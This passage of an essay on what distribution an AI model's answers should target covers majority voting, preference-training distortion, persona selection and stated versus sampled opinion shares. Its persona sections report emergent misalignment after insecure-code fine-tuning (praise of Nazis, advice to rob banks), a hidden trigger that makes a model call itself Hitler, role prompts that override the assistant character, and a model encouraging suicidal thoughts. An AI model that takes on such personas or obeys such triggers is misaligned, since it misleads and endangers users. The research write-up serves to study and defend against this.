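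The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and whether a political question has one can depend on its wording. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union with asking whether membership is better for the country. If the library question asks residents what they want, the 55% who say "every Sunday" are no more correct than the 15% who say "never".

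If 51% of a country supports a policy, a model that always gives the most common answer will produce answers in favor of it in every conversation. An election with the same split also has one winner, but the vote count is public, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the majority view.

The most common answer can also depend on how we group the answers. Suppose the 55% who want the library open every Sunday consist of 28% who want mornings and 27% who want afternoons. If these count as separate answers, "some Sundays" becomes the most common answer with 30%, though most residents want the library open every week. This problem arises constantly with language models, because the same opinion can be worded in thousands of ways.

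**Taking the majority view on each question separately can produce a set of views that nobody holds.** *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each worker will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
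|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worker 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Most common answer | yes | yes | yes | no |

A model that gave the most common answer each time would accept all three reasons for the sacrifice and then reject the sacrifice, even though no worker reasons that way. List and Pettit prove that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can turn every possible combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent collective view while treating all people alike and all propositions alike.

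As in the town forum, an ideal predictor's own answers narrow down who is speaking. If the questions come in one conversation, its answers end up reflecting one worker's consistent views, though asking in a different order could lead to a different worker's views. Nothing keeps the answers consistent with each other when users ask in separate conversations.

Even when the most common answers don't contradict each other, fewer people give all of them as the number of questions grows. If 60% of people say yes to each of 20 unrelated questions, only about one person in 27,000 says yes to all of them.

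### The likeliest text is a strange one

The same arithmetic applies to long text. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most probable run is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails. But only one run has 100 heads, while roughly 10²⁸ runs have 60. In practice, we will never see 100 heads from this coin, but we will see exactly 60 about 8% of the time and between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

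An essay involves hundreds of choices, and ordinary writers occasionally make an unusual one, such as a rare word, a digression, or an odd example. The most probable essay would contain far fewer of these than almost any real essay, so it could be a poor example of how people write.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't necessarily produce the most probable text, because the model then picks the most probable token at each step without looking ahead. Suppose 60% of essays on a topic open with one of ten equally common anecdotes, and the other 40% open with a definition, nearly always the same one. The model starts an anecdote and ends up with an opening that 6% of essays use, although nearly 40% use the standard definition.

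When only the conclusion matters, self-consistency is a better method. A model writes several solutions at an ordinary temperature, and software returns the final answer that appears most often. The solutions can vary like normal text because the vote compares only the final answers, which can be right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

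These votes all come from one model, so they can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer. Bay and Yearick explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that more samples make the vote converge on the model's most common answer. If a single sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over thousands of samples has almost no chance of being right. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models produced the right answer at least once on 6.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark, but a wrong answer won the vote.

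Voting, or choosing the most common of a model's sampled answers, can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because some of the gains were large.

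The level of agreement among samples did not reliably show whether the most common answer was right. On the questions where the samples agreed most, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are small and answer without extended reasoning, but reasoning may not solve this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Reasoning also left fewer questions on which voting could make a difference, so the overall harm was smaller than this pattern suggests.

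### What preference training favours

Many researchers expect training on people's preferences to push models towards majority views. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) say in *PERSONA* that designing for a single "representative" user may have this effect, but they build a test set and don't measure it. The earlier calculation supports this expectation. When townspeople voted for their own answers, training raised the most common answer from 55% to 85%.

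However, reward training can lead to an answer other than the most common one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model gives the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which voting theorists call the Borda winner.

Suppose 45% of a town wants the library open every Sunday, 40% some Sundays and 15% never. Everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, and the 40% in the middle prefer every Sunday to never. If raters compare each pair equally often and always choose the answer they prefer, "every Sunday" gets 45% of the votes against "some Sundays" and 85% against "never", for an average of 65%. "Some Sundays" gets 55% and 85%, for an average of 70%. Training therefore favours the compromise over the most common first choice, and most residents would probably be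 glad.

Gölz and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much people benefit on average. They give each answer a utility from 0 to 1 for each person, and assume that a person picks answer x over answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the person's utility and k measures how reliably choices follow it. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A perfect method would score 1.

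Some distortion is unavoidable, because a comparison reveals little about how much somebody cares. Let k be 5. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one particular answer and nothing from the others, while the remaining 80% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from any other. The minority picks its answer 99% of the time, but the majority, who barely care, vote against it only 62% of the time. The minority's answer therefore wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A method that uses only one comparison per person can't identify the minority's answer, even though that answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

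With many answers, the general lower bound on distortion is

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

or about 2.5 when k is 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary reward training does worse, and once it includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, its distortion can grow exponentially with k.

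The majority loses out in the example that proves this last result. Nearly everyone loves answer c, likes a slightly and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Raters mostly compare a and b with c, and b wins slightly more often than a because its few supporters choose it so consistently. If the starting model almost never produces c, the penalty keeps c rare, and training makes the model favor b over a even though almost nobody wants b.

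The theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that preference training favours majorities. The outcome depends on how strongly people care, which pairs of answers the raters see and which answers the starting model tends to produce. When the training does favour a majority, it is a majority of the raters, who may not resemble the public.

A system that knows something about its users may not need to choose one answer for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally large groups with opposite tastes. Any single policy achieves an average utility of one half, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. They also trained on simulated comparisons based on people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that adapts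 to groups. Adapting to groups is attractive for coffee, but a chatbot that told each user what their group already believed about immigration would raise other objections.

### Where the mode is defensible

Giving the most common answer works best for short questions that have a correct answer and on which people's mistakes are scattered among different wrong answers. Dates, capital cities and many calculations qualify, if the software groups answers by meaning before counting them. Developers can test whether mistakes are scattered by checking the model's most common answers on similar questions with known solutions. Bahuguna's results suggest checking hard questions separately, because a good average can hide many losses.

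Giving the most common answer is also reasonable when nearly everybody agrees, whatever the subject. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that a concentrated distribution is accurate in that case. Other decisions allow only one outcome, such as setting a town library's hours. The most common first choice is then one option, but a compromise that most people prefer in direct comparisons may be better.

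The most common answer is much less suitable when an individual asks about politics or morals, since the model doesn't need to choose one answer, or when the model is simulating a population, since the simulation must include minority answers.

Factual questions with popular misconceptions are harder to classify. They have right answers, but the most common answer among all the authors may be wrong. A developer can make a correct answer more likely by writing a context that gives more weight to people who know the subject, such as pharmacists for a question about antibiotics, and then taking the most common answer in that context. This requires the developer to decide which speakers to trust before counting answers.

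## Should the target be a chosen persona?

A developer who has to decide which speakers to trust can choose only one. The model then answers every question as that speaker would, no matter how many of the authors it predicts would disagree. Commercial chatbots already work roughly this way, and Marks and colleagues give the fullest account of how in their persona selection model.

On this account, pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training picks one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. When a user asks a chatbot something, software formats the exchange as a dialogue, and the model writes the Assistant's next line. We should therefore predict what the chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

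### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the town forum, a complaint about a late bus changed how likely each author was to be the writer. Marks and colleagues think a training example has a similar effect, but one that lasts beyond a single conversation. If developers train a model to give a certain answer, the model gives more weight to characters who would give that answer and less to the others.

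Suppose a model starts out almost sure that the Assistant is a careful helper, but gives a little weight to a sloppy coder and a saboteur. We then train it on answers containing insecure code that nobody asked for. All the numbers here are made up:

| | Careful helper | Sloppy coder | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 1% | 20% | 50% |
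| Weight after one example | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Weight after three examples | under 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

The saboteur has views on many things besides code. Training on code should therefore change the model's answers about medicine, politics and people, even though no training example mentioned them.

This gives developers a reason to consider more than whether an answer is acceptable in itself. Suppose an operator wants its instructions to the chatbot kept secret. The chatbot could keep the secret by pretending not to know of any instructions or by declining to discuss them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the Assistant to pretend would make it more willing to lie about other things, because a liar would write that reply.

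### What happened after training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one in the table. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

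A control experiment used the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. The persona account predicts this, since a careful helper would also give a teacher the examples she asked for.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A score contains much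 less information than a written example, which suggests that the model already had a general villain persona before this training.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes the rival explanation that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But in the experiments that used only a score, models without safety training became substantially worse than models with it, so earlier training seems to offer some protection.

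Wang and colleagues also looked for the villain persona inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, each tending to respond to a certain kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening each one. They identified the ten with the most control over misbehaviour.

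The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so some of the "misaligned" characters may be more like jokers than villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

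This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, but we shouldn't take the comparison with Bayes' rule too literally. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the effect of 6,000 insecure answers with 120 secure ones. In the example above, each insecure answer multiplied the odds against the helper by 50, but each secure answer only doubles the odds in the helper's favour, because a saboteur writes secure code half the time. An ideal Bayesian would hardly have changed its beliefs after those 120 answers, so fine-tuning seems to give far more weight to recent examples.

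### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The control experiment suggests a remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting. If developers can't remove all the bad answers from the training data, they can change the prompts to request the bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, when the training answers were programs that cheated by passing only the supplied tests, they changed the prompts to request such programs. The models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better, as we would expect if the prompt works by explaining the behaviour away. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant"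 to the training prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

In later tests, the bad character often came back when a prompt resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when it was asked to answer as a Python string.

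Some triggers are hard to explain in terms of characters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as those facts, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test included the same line, and was also substantial when the test prompt said never to adopt an unexpected character.

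A writer who understood that instruction would be less likely to play Hitler, so the models seem to have responded more to the shared words than to their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word meant to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing it. Prompts that negated the instruction often still produced the behaviour, and so did some that left the word out.

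Passing a standard set of questions doesn't show which character a model will adopt in other contexts. This fits the account given by Marks and colleagues, who describe the result of post-training as a spread of possible Assistants that context can narrow. Developers therefore have to test the choice of persona in many contexts, including ones that look like the worst parts of their training data.

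### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find a trait inside a model without a sparse autoencoder. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method:

1. The model answers the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one that asks for a trait, such as evil, and one that asks for its opposite.
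2. Another model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
3. Researchers average the network's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the network's activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors account for shifts in character from both prompts and training. That supports the idea that prompting and training do the same kind of thing.

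Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for these vectors in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers wrote prompts describing a man called Alex and asked what he would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The method worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from such early copies could still steer the finished assistant. Evil reached full strength early, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

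These vectors show that a base model represents traits that post-training can use. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as well as their instruction-tuned versions do. Neither result shows that a chatbot's everyday answers come from selecting a character, because a network could contain a direction for cruelty and still produce most of its answers in some other way.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) come closer to finding the selected character itself. They had three assistant models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a dimension with fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. On other dimensions, such as the one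 that separated collective beings from individuals in two of the models, it was somewhere in the middle.

The Assistant Axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average role to the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Its answer was that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations along this axis, away from the Assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo.

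They then added the axis to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Given the opening "My job is to", the models became more likely to continue as therapists or consultants and less likely to describe a religious purpose. This suggests the direction already corresponded to something like "helpful professional" before post-training, which fits the claim that developers build the Assistant from existing characters. It doesn't show that the base models already had an Assistant, because the axis came from the assistant versions.

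### Changing the cast before choosing from it

If post-training selects from the characters in the pretraining text, developers could improve the selection by changing that text. In their experiments on alignment priors, Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text about good and bad AI. Extra documents about good AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations followed by preference pairs. Even with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on extra documents about good AI. The difference survived post-training, but this may have been an easy test because the safety examples mostly covered dangerous requests from users, while the questions were about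 matters such as deception and seeking power.

The model trained on extra stories about bad AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every villain from the training text could be a mistake, because the model also needs to recognise what it should avoid.

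Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. The documents lowered scores on a set of capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also failed to protect the models from emergent misalignment, so later training can still give a model a bad persona even if it starts with a better mix of them.

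Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the chosen character into the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution describing the character's values. Another model used the constitution to write short first-person reflections, which they inserted into about 10% of the documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was benign. Post-training then used conversations in which the assistant replied in the same voice.

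With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the resulting model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without the reflections. It also did 19 points better than a model that saw the reflections only near the end of pretraining. In a smaller training run, those advantages were 2 and 4 points. The 19-point gap seems to contradict Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents work nearly as well, possibly because their synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the test, while the dilemmas here were unlike anything in the reflections. Late training may be enough to teach a model particular choices but not the values behind them.

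The benefit on moral dilemmas depended on post-training in the matching voice, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Some of the character's knowledge carried over by itself. When they removed every post-training example that cited a certain article of the constitution, the model still cited that article about a fifth as often as before. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened refusals, raising the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. This happened whether or not a model had seen the reflections, but mixing in a little of the earlier safety data prevented it.

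Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, because they post-trained models only on example answers and didn't test the much heavier reward training that commercial models go through.

### When the character slips

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three assistants stayed close to their usual place on the Assistant Axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

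Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. The assistant's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, though the name suggests a gradual slide. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Long conversations are risky partly because users write different things as they go on.

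Users can also deliberately override the character. Prompts that assigned a harmful role got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a role. These role prompts are short and ordinary enough for a person to write, while the theorem about malicious authors showed only that some harmful prompt exists.

To hold the character in place, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the network's position on the axis:

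h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the floor. The formula changes h only when the position is below the floor, raising the position to the floor and leaving everything else alone. Applying this to several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests.

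Those tests covered instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but not fiction. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so a floor might make a chatbot worse at writing a convincing villain for a novelist. Developers would have to decide how many other characters a model should still be able to play on request.

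### Goals that belong to no character

Even a perfectly stable Assistant would not be enough if something else in the model had goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything does, and describe a range of possibilities:

- On the *operating system* view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the *router* view, post-training may add a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. A chatbot trained to hold people's attention might switch characters until one of them does, even if none of the characters cares about attention.
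- On the *shoggoth* view, which takes its name from a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own purposes.

The simulation may also include other authors and actors. For example, the Assistant might be sincere but appear in a story whose author plans to corrupt the Assistant later.

In one test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means a question about dice, and tails means a plan to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

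A pure predictor of users' messages should have no preference about the coin, so post-training changed more than the Assistant's lines. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other speakers. Other behaviour is evidence against a hidden agent with steady goals. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would.

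The persona account is difficult to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as evidence for it, but they tend to attribute un-human-like behaviour to a model's limited ability to play the part. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then immediately called it correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model failed to combine two ideas of the Assistant. That may be right, but an account that can explain every mistake this way doesn't predict much. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which counts a character as a persona only if it has a stable profile that we can recognise again. Researchers could at least check whether a given Assistant meets that standard.

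The account may also become less accurate as reward training grows. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories now use about as much compute for reward training as for pretraining. Enough of it could turn the Assistant into something that no longer resembles anyone in the training text. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, though they describe that as an impression, not a measurement.

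### A character nobody has written yet

When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. The model apparently treated its character as an AI and based it on a familiar example.

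Human characters don't fit the role of an AI assistant very well either. An assistant may run as thousands of copies at once, forget each conversation when it ends, and face being switched off or retrained. Few people have written from experience about how to behave well in that position. This is a serious problem for selection, because evidence cannot raise the weight of an author whose prior weight is zero.

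Marks and colleagues therefore recommend creating the missing character by writing stories and descriptions of AIs that, for example, are comfortable with being modified and can cooperate with their own copies. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this can work for specific behaviour. Inventing a whole character is riskier than borrowing one, because we have no record of how an invented character acts when things go wrong. An invented character may also seem implausible. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an assistant to deny having feelings, the model may infer that the character has them and is hiding them.

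### Who gets to choose

Choosing a persona involves moral questions on which people disagree. In one dilemma that Minder and colleagues used, an AI discovers that somebody faked trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The models trained on reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice above all other values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Writing the constitution therefore meant, in effect, deciding how such a model should weigh honesty against patients' access to a drug.

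Anthropic chooses the persona for its own model, Claude, and publishes a description of it. The current version, Claude's constitution, dates from January 2026. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that training can draw out. A developer has good reasons to choose the persona itself. A small group of writers can make sure that the character's traits fit together, and the developer is responsible for what its product does. Publishing the description also lets outsiders compare it with the model's behaviour.

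The main objection is that a few employees of one company are choosing a character that will talk to millions of people. The company also has its own interests. For instance, it decides how the character should feel about being a commercial product, and Claude Opus 4.6 has expressed discomfort with being one. People can criticise that decision because the document is published, but they have no vote on it.

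The public could instead help choose the persona. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. *A theory of appropriateness* suggests that people more readily accept a collective choice they dislike if they had some say in it, and this may also be true of a chatbot's character. A broad group may also notice problems that a company's staff would miss.

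But rules that win separate votes may not describe a coherent character. In List and Pettit's example, workers voted to accept every reason for a sacrifice and then voted against the sacrifice. A public could similarly vote for an assistant that is always frank and never upsets anyone. If training examples work as evidence about a character, contradictory rules would make the Assistant's character less clear, so how it behaves in each conversation would depend more on chance.

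It seems better to ask the public about priorities and limits, such as whether honesty should outweigh kindness when they conflict, and to have a small group write one character that respects the answers. The public could then judge the character by how it handles real cases. Somebody would still have to decide which public to ask, as they would if the model were matching a distribution.

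## Can a model know the distribution without answering from it?

The three targets conflict only when a single reply has to meet all of them. A pollster who knows that 15% of the town never wants the library open on Sundays gives every caller the same figures, rather than saying "never" to 15% of callers. Similarly, a language model could write "55% every Sunday, 30% some Sundays, 15% never" when somebody asks what the town thinks, and answer other questions in one consistent voice.

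A model's *sampled* shares are how often it gives each answer when many people ask it the question separately. Its *stated* shares are the percentages it writes when asked how a group would answer. Distributional pluralism concerns the sampled shares. The two can differ even in a base model, because the sampled shares draw on residents' own posts and the stated shares draw on articles about polls.

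### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model: reading its probabilities for the answer letters, having it write a string of 30 letters as if 30 people had answered, and asking it to state the percentages.

The first test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the chance of heads, so the model didn't have to guess it. The model's probability for the token "H" was still far from the figure in the prompt. Its stated probabilities and the share of heads when it wrote 30 flips in a row were much closer.

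The main test used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. Each prompt named a group, and some also gave the group's real answers to five other questions. The scores are average total variation distances from the group's answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 letters | Letter probabilities |
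|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, would score 0.363. The letter probabilities scored worse than this and the stated percentages scored better, so the percentages contained real information about the group. Adjusting the temperature improved GPT-4's letter probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, which suggests that they favoured sensible answers but far too strongly. The same adjustment barely improved Llama's letter probabilities.

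Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranges from 9% more error for GPT-3.5 to 44% more for Opus. Some of this gap is due to chance, because even 30 letters drawn from the group's true shares would differ from those shares by 0.115 on average.

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the American opinion questions and the books. The workers' estimates were an average distance of 0.250 from the real percentages, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same material. The researchers don't find this encouraging, because nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about one another, and Americans are known to misjudge the opposing party. A distance of 0.204 also means about a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the real ones.

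### Why describing is easier than sampling

A model that writes 30 answers in one reply can balance each new answer against the earlier ones. It can't do this across separate conversations, so the right variety has to come from the token probabilities, which post-training often concentrates on a few answers.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether better prompts could fix this. Eight prompts asked for one draw at a time, including one that named the model's bias, one that gave examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With these prompts, the distances from the target distributions ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When the model instead listed many examples in a single reply, or stated the probabilities, the distance was 0.03.

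Training can change how well a model's answers match the distribution it states. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Centaur, the model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments, ranked second at sampling and last at stating percentages, whereas most general-purpose models were better at stating percentages than at sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains a model to draw answers in the proportions it states, by scoring each draw in light of the model's other draws for the same prompt. One to three hours of training on a graphics processor substantially improved sampling, including from stated opinion distributions, and largely preserved the model's other abilities. This training can make a model's answers consistent with its own estimates, but it can't correct a wrong estimate.

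Meister and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of having ordinary software draw the answers from the stated percentages. That works for one question, but with several, nothing would link a simulated person's answer on the car park to their answer on parking permits. Stating the links as well soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers.

### When the two distributions disagree about the winner

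*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that models state for each answer with the probabilities they assign to the answer letters. It used questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and asked three open assistant models to answer as a typical respondent from each place. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest letter probability. A model can therefore score well on its stated percentages but never give the answer it rated most common, if software always picks the most probable letter.

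Stated percentages came closer to people's answers overall than the letter probabilities did, but they were no better at identifying the most popular answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the stated percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the letter probabilities 0.75 to 0.81. The stated percentages did better overall because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, entropy averaged 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities.

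Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two:

D = w × (letter probabilities) + (1 − w) × (stated percentages)

They choose the weight w that minimises the distance between D and the stated percentages, plus a penalty whenever D's top answer differs from the model's own. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a model's stated distribution for the library question is 50/30/20, but its letter probabilities are 10/85/5. With w at 0.25, the average is about 40/44/16, so the leading answer becomes "some Sundays", which is also the answer the model would give. The town's real answers are 55/30/15, so averaging increases the distance to those answers from 0.05 to 0.15 and makes the leading answer wrong.

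In tests on six models and three sets of questions, the average agreed with the model's own leading answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. But it was further from people's answers, with total variation distance rising from 28.8% to 33.8%. Liu and colleagues consider this worthwhile because they give a point of agreement the same weight as a point of distance. The average would suit someone auditing a chatbot, who needs a single description of both its estimates and its behaviour. Someone forecasting public opinion would be better served by the stated percentages, which are more accurate, because agreement with the model's own answer doesn't help them.

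### A nearly even target is easy to match

When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B stated matched the answers of Mongolians more closely than those of any other population except Americans. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but its percentages were spread fairly evenly across the answer options, as were Mongolians' answers.

A perfect match scores 1, and we can compare each result with the score for giving every answer an equal share:

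| Country | OLMo's score | Equal shares | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The raw scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost the same, but a model with no knowledge at all could get most of Mongolia's score. Early base models seemed to resemble low-income Americans for the same reason.

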